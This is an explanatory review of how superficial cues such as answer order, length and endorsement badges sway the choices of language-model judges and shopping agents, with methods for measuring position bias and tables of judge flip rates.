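# Superficial cues in the choices of language-model judges and agents

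## What is a superficial cue, and when is it wrong to use one?

A superficial cue is a feature of an option or its presentation that influences a choice more than it should. Such cues matter for language models because people now use these models to make choices. An LLM judge is a language model that scores an answer or picks the best of two or more, usually so that developers can compare chatbots without paying human raters. A decision agent is a language model that chooses among products, suppliers or job candidates for a user and may act on the choice, for example by buying a product. In both cases, the choice should depend on some quality, called the criterion, such as correctness or value for money.

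Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, give an early example of a judge whose verdict changed with the order of the answers. They showed GPT-4 (the March 2023 version) two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan, one from GPT-3.5 and one from Vicuna-13B, a smaller chatbot of their own. When GPT-3.5's answer came first, GPT-4 preferred it and wrote that it was more detailed and covered a wider range of topics, such as dress code and language. After the researchers swapped the order, GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer, again calling it more detailed and wider-ranging. This time it cited titles and eye contact, and added that GPT-3.5's answer had less depth.

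Both verdicts cite accurate details, since GPT-3.5's answer does mention dress code and Vicuna's does mention eye contact. But each answer has seven bullet points between an opening and a closing line, so the claim of "a wider range" has little support in either order. The two verdicts also contradict each other.

(One reversal proves little by itself, since a judge that is merely unsteady would produce reversals too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) lists, for GPT-4o-mini, how often the verdict changed on single questions: 0% on two knowledge questions, 46% on one coding question and one mathematics question. The pull of position shows only over many pairs, when the reversals lean the same way.)

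### How a judge and an agent choose

A judge receives its whole task in one prompt. In their default template, Zheng and colleagues tell the model to act as an impartial judge and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They also tell it not to let the order of the answers, their length or the assistants' names affect its decision. The user's question and the two answers, labelled A and B, follow. The model writes a short explanation, called a rationale, and ends with a verdict of A, B, or C for a tie. A template in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) is almost the same, including the warning about order and length. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 and ChatGPT sometimes reversed their verdicts when the answers were swapped, even with a similar warning in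 the prompt.

A judge can also grade one answer at a time on a scale of 1 to 10, or compare both answers with a reference solution. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, includes one judge that gives a preference without explanation and another that writes its own answer to the question before analysing the two candidates.

A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that follows the verdict cannot have helped to produce it. Wang and colleagues noticed that a common template asked for the scores before the explanation, and they reversed the order. Some evaluation software skips the written response and takes the verdict from the probabilities that the model assigns to its first word. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested this shortcut in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, using five small judges from the Qwen3, Llama and Phi families. On 924 pairs, the judge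 had not been about to open with a verdict. Taking one from its first word anyway mostly selected whichever answer came first. Swapping the order of the answers changed which one won on 89.7% of those pairs, compared with 47.5% when the researchers let the judge finish writing. Part of what looks like a judge's preference for the first answer can therefore come from the method used to extract its verdict.

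A decision agent's inputs are similar to a judge's. The user states a need, such as a quiet dishwasher under 600 euros, and the agent reads a list of options, often many more than two, each with a price, a star rating, a brand and perhaps a badge such as "best seller". But a judge has both answers in full and can check them line by line if it knows the subject, while an agent sees only a description of each product, often from someone who wants to sell it. The agent therefore has to rely on indirect evidence more than a judge does. The criterion also varies from user to user, and the agent's choice may lead to a payment, whereas a judge only outputs a letter.

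### Which cues deserve weight

The terms "cue" and "criterion" come from psychology. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) organises its review of human decisions around Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which a person sees the criterion only through a set of cues. How well a cue predicts the criterion is a separate question from how much the person relies on it. Relying on a cue is a mistake to the extent that the person gives it more weight than its predictive value justifies.

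A little probability makes this exact. Let $c$ be the cue and $x$ everything else the chooser has taken in about options A and B. Then

$$\log\frac{P(A\text{ better}\mid x,c)}{P(B\text{ better}\mid x,c)}=\log\frac{P(A\text{ better}\mid x)}{P(B\text{ better}\mid x)}+\log\frac{P(c\mid A\text{ better},x)}{P(c\mid B\text{ better},x)}$$

The last term measures how much evidence the cue provides, and a rational chooser gives the cue that much weight. The amount depends on $x$. Suppose the longer of two answers is the better one in 60% of pairs. For a judge that knows only the lengths, the term is $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.41$. For a judge that has read both answers and assessed them perfectly, it is zero, because $x$ already includes whatever made the longer answers better. Real judges fall somewhere between these two cases.

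**Order** is the clearest case. If an experimenter shuffles the answers or shows them in both orders, position carries no information, so the last term is zero and any reliance on position is an error. The label "Assistant A" also carries no information, though Zheng and colleagues found that Claude-v1 favored the answer with that label. Outside experiments, position can be informative. When a shop sorts its results by relevance, for example, a product's place near the top is some evidence that it suits the buyer.

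Length, formatting, brand names and endorsement badges are sometimes evidence of the criterion. Long answers often contain more information, and headings may come from a writer who organized the material well. A known brand may predict things that a product listing leaves out, such as how long a motor lasts. The value of a badge as evidence depends on the testing behind it. It is strong evidence if a laboratory took the product apart, and no evidence if the seller bought the badge.

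A bias toward longer answers is hard to prove because length can go along with quality. If a judge picks the longer answer in 70% of pairs, the longer answer may have been better in 70% of pairs. The experimenter must either measure how length relates to quality in that set of answers or build pairs in which the extra length adds nothing useful. Zheng and colleagues built such pairs. They took answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the items without adding information, and put the rephrased items before the originals, so that five items became ten. In their printed example, on the central dogma of molecular biology, Claude-v1 called the padded answer fuller and more insightful, while GPT-4 identified the redundancy and chose the shorter answer.

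Most cues are harder to vary on their own than padding is. The same researchers could not determine whether judges favour their own writing, partly because they saw no easy way to rephrase an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. Brands are difficult for a different reason. Even when two listings differ only in brand name, the brand may be evidence about facts that neither listing contains. Preferring the known name in such a pair is brand bias by the usual definition, but it may or may not be a mistake.

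The judge's instructions add to the confusion. The default template lists depth and level of detail as criteria, but three sentences later it rules out length as one. A judge that rewards depth and detail will often pick the longer answer.

A shopping agent should normally consider price and star ratings, but it can give them too much weight. It might choose a product rated 4.8 stars by nine buyers over one rated 4.7 by nine thousand, or save the user two euros by choosing a product without the quiet motor they asked for. We can only call this overweighting if we know which trade-offs the user would accept, and users rarely spell those out.

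### Attribute substitution

One explanation for why a chooser overweights a cue is attribute substitution, which *Representativeness Revisited* (Kahneman and Frederick, 2002) describes and Kahneman restated in his Nobel lecture that year. When a person finds a target attribute hard to assess, they instead assess a related "heuristic attribute" that comes to mind more readily, normally without being aware of the substitution. For example, someone estimating what share of long-distance relationships break up within a year may in effect report how easily swift breakups come to mind.

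Kahneman describes a strict test of this hypothesis. Participants read a sketch of an invented graduate student, Tom W. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely he resembled a typical student in each. Another group ranked the fields by how many students they had. The psychologists had written the sketch so that Tom resembled students in the less popular fields, and the two rankings correlated at −0.65. A third group, graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be in each. They should have relied on the numbers of students, because the sketch was supposedly based on personality tests of dubious validity from Tom's school days, but their ranking correlated at 0.97 with the ranking by resemblance.

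One could run the same design on an LLM judge by asking it in some runs which of two answers is longer or more detailed, and in others which is more correct, using pairs where the longer or more detailed answer is not the more correct one. If the judge's verdicts on correctness follow length, substitution describes its behavior well. Substitution does not describe position bias well, because the heuristic attribute has to be related to the target, and an answer's position is unrelated to its correctness.

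Kahneman concedes that a judgment may sometimes just reflect how people understood the question. For example, they can reasonably take a question about who will win a basketball game as one about which team is stronger. Similarly, a judge may favor detailed answers because its prompt asks for detail. This explanation has to be ruled out before the judge's choice is called an error.

His account of blur fits length and brand names well. Blurred contours are a good cue to the distance of a mountain, but people who rely on them overestimate distances in fog and underestimate them on clear days. Observers know the weather and could allow for it, but mostly they don't. Padding makes an answer longer without making it better, just as fog blurs a mountain without moving it farther away. A judge whose prompt warns it about length is like an observer who knows about the fog, in that it could correct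 for the cue but may not.

### The stocking experiment

The best-known case of people choosing by one thing and citing another involves position. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked passers-by in shops to judge clothing in what looked like a consumer survey. In one study, 52 people compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. In another, 378 people compared four different nightgowns. Each person said which item was the best quality and then explained the choice.

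People chose the article on the far right much more often than chance would predict. With the stockings, they preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it could have affected the choice, almost everyone said no. The psychologists discovered the effect by accident while trying, without success, to influence people through the smell of the garments.

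Besides missing real influences, people in their studies also reported one that was absent. Students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage about a messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported, yet 86% of those who had read it said that it had increased the impact.

Psychologists and philosophers still disagree about whether the shoppers were wrong about themselves. Newell and Shanks object that position was probably never the direct cause of the choices. Suppose a shopper inspects the stockings from left to right and follows the rule "if this pair is as good as the last one, prefer this pair". With identical stockings, the shopper ends up choosing the rightmost pair, and one who cites quality is describing the comparison honestly. A commentary printed with their review adds that where no good reason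 exists, any reason a person gives must be wrong, which reveals little about choices where there is a reason to find. That is a fair point about the stockings, but it is weaker against the nightgowns, which did differ and also showed a position effect, though Nisbett and Wilson give its size only for the stockings. Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences. The most recent contribution, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), sides with the shoppers. It argues that the sceptics blame introspection for missing the causes of a decision, when the proper object of introspection is the process of deciding.

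### How far the parallel reaches

In both the stockings case and the Japanese etiquette case, position affects the choice, but the chooser gives a sensible reason about quality. So a model's fluent rationale for its choice is weak evidence that the attribute it names produced that choice. Testing this requires changing the attribute and seeing whether the choice changes.

The shoppers' behaviour does not show that a model is "unaware" of anything in the way a shopper might be, or that the same process explains the choices of both. The shoppers tended to choose the last item. When Wang and colleagues tested language models, GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer and ChatGPT the second, so one shopping habit does not explain both models' preferences. Zheng and colleagues suspected that the cause was the models' training data or left-to-right architecture, but left the question open.

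The complaint about tests that give the chooser nothing else to go on applies only partly to language-model judges. Position does matter most when the answers are close in quality. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to 80 questions in both orders, and its results conflicted on 46.3% of them when Vicuna-13B faced ChatGPT, but on only 5.0% when Vicuna-13B faced the much weaker Alpaca-13B. But even when a judge's verdict depends on position, one answer may still be better. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench, which marks one answer in each pair as the better one. Their first verdicts matched that mark on 60–69% of the pairs where the judge kept its verdict after the answers were swapped, and on 47–51% of the pairs where it flipped, which is about chance. The judges failed to find the right answer in those flipped pairs even though there was one, which is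 a worse failing than picking one of four identical stockings.

Models also permit experiments that can't be done on shoppers. An experimenter can show the same pair in both orders to a judge that has no memory of the first trial, and can also change the judge's internal activations. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) ran each judge on a pair of answers, ran it again with the answers swapped, copied the activations at the point of decision from the second run into the first, and recorded whether the verdict changed. For 39 of 41 judges, doing this at some depth in the network changed the verdict on most of the 8 to 12 pairs tested. This shows where in the network the verdict is settled but not which attribute settled it, because the copied activations carry over everything the judge had computed about both answers.

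## How can we tell which attribute a model used?

To learn whether an attribute affects a model's choices, researchers change that attribute, hold everything else fixed and see whether the choices change. They can swap the order of the options, alter one feature of one option, or vary many attributes at random and fit a statistical model to the choices. Swapping takes the least work, but it only tests for position. Fitting a statistical model takes thousands of choices, but it lets researchers express the effect of a badge as an equivalent difference in price.

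### Swapping the order

The experimenter shows a judge answers X and Y in both orders. A judge that goes by content alone picks the same answer both times, so its verdict should change from "A" to "B" or the reverse. If it outputs the same letter twice, it has picked a different answer each time.

Two statistics summarise the results. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer changes when the two answers swap places. Aggregate position bias is |P(first) − 0.5|, where P(first) is the share of all verdicts, across both orders, that favour the answer shown first.

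A judge can have a high flip rate and no aggregate bias, so a developer who checks only the aggregate bias could miss the effect of order. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders, giving 200 verdicts. It picks the first-shown answer both times in 30 pairs, the second-shown answer both times in another 30, and the same answer regardless of order in the remaining 40. Its preference changed in 60 pairs, so the flip rate is 60%. The first-shown answer wins 60 verdicts in the first group and none in the second. It wins 40 in the last group, because an answer that wins in both orders appears first exactly once. That makes 100 verdicts out of 200, so the aggregate bias is 0.

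More generally, let $f$ be the share of pairs in which the judge picks the first-shown answer both times, and $s$ the share in which it picks the second-shown answer both times. If the judge must always choose one answer, then

$$\text{flip rate}=f+s,\qquad \text{aggregate bias}=\frac{|f-s|}{2}$$

The aggregate bias is therefore at most half the flip rate, and it reaches that limit only when every flip leans the same way.

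*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports a milder real case, in which JEV, a model it compares with language models, was tested on paired comparisons from two political science studies. The flip rates were nearly equal, at 8.8% and 8.5%. But in one study JEV leaned toward the option listed second, with a bias of 0.036, while in the other its leanings almost cancelled out, leaving a bias of 0.003.

An experimenter who uses only one order can't separate position from preference. *MEDit-Bench* (2026) had an LLM judge compare videos edited by people with videos edited by AI. The judge preferred the human edit 55.6% of the time when that video came first, and 20.2% of the time when it came second. Using only the first order would have put people slightly ahead, while using only the second would have put AI ahead by four to one. Averaged over both orders, the judge preferred the human edit 37.9% of the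 time. If there were no ties, it chose the first video in 67.7% of all comparisons.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, write this separation as a pair of equations. In slightly simplified notation, let $d$ be the judge's preference for X on content and $b$ its lean toward the first slot, both in log-odds. Then

$$\text{log-odds of X when first}=d+b,\qquad \text{log-odds of X when second}=d-b$$

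Showing a pair in only one order gives either $d + b$ or $d - b$, which isn't enough to find both values. With both orders, $d$ is half the sum of the two log-odds and $b$ is half their difference. For example, if a judge prefers X 80% of the time when X comes first and 60% when it comes second, the log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41. Then $d$ is about 0.90, which corresponds to preferring X 71% of the time without any position effect, and $b$ is about 0.49. However, the full model of Zhang and colleagues uses a single position parameter per judge for all pairs, so its estimate of that parameter would be roughly zero for the judge in the 100-pair example.

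Leaving out the swap can change which answers a developer keeps. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges select the best of several answers by comparing every pair once, always with the earlier-listed answer first. The listing order was almost unrelated to quality. With four candidates, DeepSeek-V4-Flash selected the last-listed answer 44.6% of the time and Nemotron-3-Nano selected the first-listed answer 67.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected without a position effect.

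The same researchers also paired an answer with itself, so that any verdict other than a tie had to come from its position. Nemotron declared a tie in only 42.3% of these comparisons and leaned heavily toward the first slot. DeepSeek and a third judge, Qwen3.5-9B, declared ties in 95.8% and 99.6%, but both leaned toward the second slot when the researchers swapped the order of the answers in 500 ordinary comparisons. Identical texts are presumably easy to recognise as a tie, so passing this test doesn't rule out position bias between answers that differ.

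### Flips that the order did not cause

A judge's verdict can also flip because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If a judge prefers X with probability $p$ in either order, two independent runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 18% when $p$ is 0.9 and 50% when $p$ is 0.5. A flip rate of 18% is therefore possible without any position bias.

Temperature controls this randomness, and setting it to zero reduces the problem but does not remove it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* put 29 questions to two OpenAI judges 50 times each. At the default temperature, 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from that judge's most common verdict on the question. At temperature zero, with ten repeats, the figures were 2.8% and 7.9%. The paper calls this percentage a "flip rate", but it is not the flip rate defined above. The paper also randomised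 the order across repeats, so the figures include any effect of order as well as the noise.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) gives a cleaner baseline. Ayyagari kept the order fixed and the temperature at zero, ran every comparison ten times, and counted how often two runs gave different verdicts. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts differed 0.13% of the time, while the rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were between 5% and 10%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average on Arena-Hard was 4.9%. Most of its verdicts never changed, but on the comparisons where they did, two runs differed about 40% of the time.

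We can address this by measuring both kinds of change on the same pairs and comparing them. *JEV versus LLMs* replayed 493 identical requests and got the same winner in 98.6% of them. Noise of about 1.4% can explain only a small part of flip rates above 8%. The pairs need to be the same because inconsistency depends on how close the two answers are, as *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues.

These checks double or triple the cost of an evaluation. To reduce the need for repeat runs, *Will the Judge Flip?* trains a simple classifier on the judge's internal activations with the answers in one order to predict whether the verdict would flip in the other. The researchers still had to run both orders to label the flips for training.

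Ties make flip rates harder to compare. Ayyagari counts a change from "X is better" to "tie" as a flip, just like a change from X to Y. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark about advertising in chatbot answers, likewise counts a judge as stable only if it reverses its A and B verdicts after a swap and keeps its ties. Its eight judges failed this test 31.4% of the time on average. That rate can't be compared directly with a flip rate from a study in which the judge had to pick a winner.

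Forbidding ties loses information instead. Suppose X wins 60% of forced choices. The judge may have had a real preference in every case, split 60 to 40. Or it may have preferred X in 30% of cases and the alternative in 20%, had no preference in the other half, and broken those ties in the same 60-to-40 proportion. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish these possibilities, no matter how many are collected. But a judge that is allowed to declare ties may still not do so. The two judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* had that option, yet they kept naming winners between answers whose average scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale when the judges graded each answer separately.

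### A repeatable judge can still be biased

A judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdicts every time we reran the test, but those verdicts would be worthless. In measurement terms, the judge would be reliable but not valid.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found judges that come close to this. They tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 and, for 17 of them, repeated each evaluation three to five times at temperature zero. Their measure of test-retest reliability is 1 if the repeated verdicts agree perfectly and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with human verdicts, Qwen 3 8B had both the highest reliability, 0.992, and the largest position bias, 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash came second on both, with 0.988 and 0.125.

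The formula linking bias to flip rate does not apply to the MT-Bench figures, because judges could declare ties and the researchers measured the two quantities in separate runs. With forced choices, a bias of 0.192 would require a flip rate of at least 38.4%, but the reported rate for Qwen 3 8B is 18.9%. Ties can also distort the bias measure itself, |P(first) − 0.5|. If they count as verdicts, a judge that called every pair a tie would have a P(first) of 0 and a measured bias of 0.5.

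The flip rates support the same conclusion without this difficulty. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively better, Qwen 3 8B seldom changed its verdict when rerun (reliability 0.979), but it changed its preference in 36.7% of pairs when the answers swapped places, so it was responding to the order.

GPT-5.4-mini and MiniMax M2.7 showed the reverse pattern on MT-Bench, with aggregate biases of only 0.013 and 0.020 but flip rates of 13.7% and 18.1%. They were the two least repeatable judges, so some of those flips are probably noise. Others may come from opposite leanings that cancel in the aggregate, as in the 100-pair example.

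It is also easy to rule out a cue on weak evidence. In a pilot study, Ayyagari had Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly compare two Gemini models in both orders. The judge disagreed with itself at nearly the same rate in each order, 2.86% and 2.89%, which he cites among his reasons for ruling out position bias on that pair. But similar rates are not evidence about position bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would have a rate of 0% in both orders. His other reason, that the same model won overall in either order, is stronger. It rules out a judge that chooses by position alone, but as he acknowledges, position could still affect close comparisons.

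### Changing one feature

To test a cue other than position, the experimenter makes two versions of a text that differ only in that cue. The judge can compare the versions directly or evaluate each in a separate run.

*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) used the direct comparison to test formatting. It showed judges the same factual answer twice, once as plain text and once with a Markdown bullet in front, and asked which was more faithful to the facts. Because the words were the same, a consistent preference for the bulleted version could not come from the facts. But the test kept the two versions in a fixed order, so a preference for one position could be mistaken for a preference about bullets, or could hide one. The result also depended on the length of the text after the bullet. Comparisons of this kind also need to swap the order and use texts of more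 than one length.

A direct comparison between texts that differ only in a cue is sensitive because the judge has nothing else to go on. But the objection to the four identical pairs of stockings applies here too, because the same cue may matter very little when the texts differ in substance. To test this, one can have the judge compare two different answers, with and without the cue added to one of them, and see whether its choice changes.

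Separate runs also work for judges that label a single text. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), a judge labels a text as biased toward one side, biased toward the other, or not biased, then labels a noisy version with the same meaning. The paper compares each judge's second label with its own first label because judges have different leanings on clean text. It separates changes from "not biased" to a side, from a side to "not biased", and from one side to the other. If noise only made a judge erratic, there would be no particular reason for either of the first two changes to outnumber the other. If labels change from "not biased" to a side much more often than the reverse, the noise is making the judge more likely to call a text biased. This comparison doesn't show whether the first label was right.

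Looking for patterns in existing answers can miss a judge's use of length that editing the answers might reveal. Norman and colleagues define verbosity bias as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. On MT-Bench it was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, so longer answers had almost no overall advantage in those pairs. A judge might still favor an answer if someone made it longer. If the longer answers in the set tended to be slightly worse, a judge could mark them down for quality and reward them for length, leaving a correlation of zero.

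Statistical adjustment can only partly show which attribute a model used. Gondara and colleagues trained small models on answers that an LLM judge had selected, and other judges preferred these models' answers to those of models trained on random answers. Adjusting for length and Markdown changed these advantages by less than 0.02. But training may affect both the quality and the length of a model's answers, so adjusting for length afterward is not equivalent to setting it in an experiment. The researchers call their adjustment a sensitivity check rather than a causal control.

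### Randomising many attributes at once

A shopping agent sees prices, ratings, reviews, badges and positions together, so testing them one at a time won't show how it trades them off. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight categories, such as toothpaste or washing machines, they generated 500 versions of the page. In every version they shuffled the products, randomly assigned badges such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick", and altered the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. Endorsed products in a real shop may also be better products, and assigning the badges at random separates the effect of an endorsement from the effect of product quality.

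They then fitted a conditional logit, a model of choice that Daniel McFadden described in 1974. It gives each option $j$ a score, which is a weighted sum of its attributes:

$$V_j=\beta_{\text{price}}\ln(\text{price}_j)+\beta_{\text{rating}}\,\text{rating}_j+\beta_{\text{badge}}\,\text{badge}_j+\dots+\theta_j$$

Here $\text{badge}_j$ is 1 if the product has the badge and 0 otherwise, and $\theta_j$ is the product's baseline appeal. The probability of choosing option $j$ is

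$$P(j)=\frac{\exp(V_j)}{\sum_k \exp(V_k)}$$

The model exponentiates each score to make it positive, and an option's chance of selection is its share of the total. (The same formula follows if the agent picks the option with the highest $V_j$ plus a random error from a particular bell-like distribution. The paper puts that error inside the exponent, which looks like a mistake.) A computer then searches for the coefficients ($\beta$s) that make the observed choices most probable. Each coefficient is a revealed weight, which estimates how strongly an attribute influences the agent's choices. The estimate is based on the choices themselves, not on anything the agent wrote about them.

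For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficient of the "Overall Pick" badge was 1.060. Adding the badge multiplies the odds of selection by $e^{1.060}$, or about 2.9, so if the agent would choose a product 10% of the time without the badge, it would choose it 24.3% of the time with the badge.

To turn this into an exchange rate, ask how far the seller could raise the price before the increase cancelled the badge. The score must stay the same, so

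$$\beta_{\text{badge}}+\beta_{\text{price}}\ln\frac{\text{new price}}{\text{old price}}=0$$

$$\frac{\text{new price}}{\text{old price}}=\exp\left(-\frac{\beta_{\text{badge}}}{\beta_{\text{price}}}\right)$$

The price coefficient for Claude Sonnet 4 was −1.623. Dividing the badge's coefficient, 1.060, by 1.623 gives 0.653, and $e^{0.653}$ is about 1.92, so the badge offsets a 92% price increase. If the researchers had entered the price in dollars instead of its logarithm, the ratio would have been the badge's value in dollars.

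The ratio is also better than the raw coefficients for comparing agents. An agent that chooses more erratically has all its coefficients closer to zero, even if it makes the same trade-offs on average. Dividing one coefficient by another removes this common factor.

An exchange rate depends on the assumptions of the statistical model used to estimate it. The 92% figure assumes that the effect of price keeps the same logarithmic form until the price has nearly doubled. The conditional logit also assumes that the relative odds of choosing two products don't depend on what else is on the page, which can fail if, say, a near copy of one of them appears. And $\theta_j$ absorbs everything the experimenters left unchanged in a listing, such as the brand name and the picture, so we can't tell from this experiment how much either affected the choices.

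Some studies instead report the share of the variation in choices that each attribute explains. That share depends heavily on how widely the experimenter varied each attribute, because an attribute's contribution to the variance of the score is its coefficient squared times its own variance. For example, using only Claude Sonnet 4's coefficients for price and rating (4.913 per star for rating), rating accounts for 90% of the variance in the score if ratings have a standard deviation of 0.1 stars and log prices have one of 0.1. If the standard deviation of log prices is 0.5 and that of ratings is unchanged, rating accounts for 27%, even though the agent's coefficients are the same.

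The choice of judges can matter just as much. Gondara and colleagues tested three judges with five scoring formats and measured how well the scores agreed with reference scores from GPT-4. The choice of judge explained 22–50% of the variation in agreement, depending on the measure. When they left out Nemotron, whose scores agreed less with the reference under every format, that share fell to 0.1–0.4%. A finding such as "the judge matters less than the format" is therefore specific to the judges and formats studied.

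### What a causal effect leaves open

Allouah and colleagues assigned the badges at random, so the badge coefficient measures a causal effect. If the badge were removed from a listing and nothing else on the page changed, the agent would choose that product less often, whatever reasons appear in its rationale.

The badge's coefficient doesn't show how the badge affects the agent's choices, because several mechanisms could produce the same value. The agent may infer from the badge that the product is good, the badge may lead it to give the rest of the listing more weight, or the words "Overall Pick" may simply fit well with an instruction to select one product. The formula doesn't show how the agent chooses either, since a weighted sum could fit the choices fairly well even if the agent first looked for a badge and then compared prices. Allouah and colleagues write that agents treat endorsements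 as credible signals, which is a reasonable guess, but their experiment does not test it.

One could test whether an agent uses the badge as evidence by changing the page's description of how the shop awards it. In some trials the description would be that the shop awards the badge after laboratory tests, and in others that it awards badges at random. An agent that uses the badge as evidence should give it a lot of weight in the first case and none in the second. If the weight barely changed, the badge would be influencing the agent in some other way.

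Even price has this ambiguity. A higher price means the user pays more, but it may also be a sign of quality. The coefficient of −1.623 is the net of any effects these two had on the agent's choices, and more data from the same experiment would not separate them.

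## How far does the order of the answers decide a judge's verdict?

Since 2023, researchers have measured how the order of the answers affects LLM judges. Their results range from almost no effect to a reversed verdict in two thirds of pairs when the answers are swapped. Some of the results that differ most are for the same model.

### The first measurements

Zheng and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both reported position bias in 2023. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) then tested 15 judges for it, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, using MT-Bench and DevBench, a benchmark of software development tasks. Every comparison paired a model's answer with Vicuna-13B's on MT-Bench and with a human's on DevBench.

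The study reported three measures. Repetition stability is the share of runs that give the most common verdict when the same prompt is run three times. Position consistency is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, or one minus the flip rate. Preference fairness shows which position the judge favors, from −1 if it always picks the first answer to 1 if it always picks the second.

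Stability was generally above 0.85, and 0.97 for GPT-4, so randomness could explain only some of the flips. On MT-Bench, where the judges had to name a winner, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet flipped on 18% of pairs, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro flipped on 43%. The worst case was Claude 3 Haiku on DevBench, where it flipped on 77% of pairs. Its fairness score there was 0.75, so in most pairs it favoured whichever answer came second.

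A judge's preference for the first or second answer could also change with the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no preference on MT-Bench (0.01) but favoured the second answer on DevBench (0.22). GPT-4 also had almost none on MT-Bench (0.02) but favoured the first answer on DevBench (−0.13).

With three answers to choose from instead of two, GPT-4o's consistency fell from 0.76 to 0.68 and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 0.70 to 0.34. Part of that drop is expected, because a judge that picked at random would choose the same answer every time across two orders half the time, but across three orders only one time in nine.

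The best-known finding of Shi and colleagues is that judges are more consistent when the gap in quality between the answers is larger. This is plausible, but the researchers computed the gap from the judges' own verdicts. They took a model's win rate against its opponent, counted ties and reversals as half a win, and measured the distance from 50%. If $w$ and $l$ are the shares of pairs that the model wins and loses in both orders, then

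$$\text{gap}=\left|w+\frac{1-w-l}{2}-\frac12\right|=\frac{|w-l|}{2}\le\frac{\text{consistency}}{2}$$

A gap of 0.4 therefore requires consistency of at least 0.8, so the gap and consistency would tend to rise together even if quality had no effect on flips. Wang and colleagues found many more conflicting results against a close rival than against a much weaker one. That finding does not depend on this definition, but it comes from only two pairings.

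### Results from 2026

The widest set of recent figures comes from Norman and colleagues, who tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. The table shows 13 of those judges.

| Judge (release) | Aggregate bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 0.002 | not measured | not measured |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
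| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 0.004 | 9.5% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) | 0.015 | 4.1% | 8.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 (March 2026) | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | 0.041 | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
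| DeepSeek V3.2 (December 2025) | 0.094 | 8.8% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B (April 2025) | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

Newer models do not always have less bias. Among OpenAI's flagship models, bias rose from 0.045 for GPT-4o to 0.053 for GPT-4.1 and 0.083 for GPT-5.4. The researchers had predicted that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, which can reason at length before they answer, would all stay below 0.05, and only Gemini did. However, the researchers had switched this reasoning off or capped it, so these figures don't show how the models would judge with it on.

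Ties may also distort the bias column. If ties count as verdicts, a judge that favors neither position but calls a tie 16.6% of the time gets the same score as GPT-5.4.

Soumik (2026), in a different paper also called *Judging the Judges*, concludes that position bias is now negligible. He gave five judges 50 pairs of identical answers and allowed them to declare a tie. Each judge's score was the share of verdicts for the first slot minus the share for the second. No score was above 0.04, a net difference of two verdicts out of 50. One of the five judges was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has the second-largest bias in the table above. As Gondara and colleagues found with other judges, a model can call identical texts a tie and still favour one slot when the texts differ.

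The software developer Lech Mazur got a very different result from a benchmark he announced on 21 April 2026. According to his launch thread, judges compared two lightly edited versions of the same story, in both orders. In 45% of "decisive" pairs, the median model changed its choice when the order was swapped. GPT-5.4, with high reasoning effort, did so in 66%. Averaged over the models, judges picked the story shown first 63% of the time.

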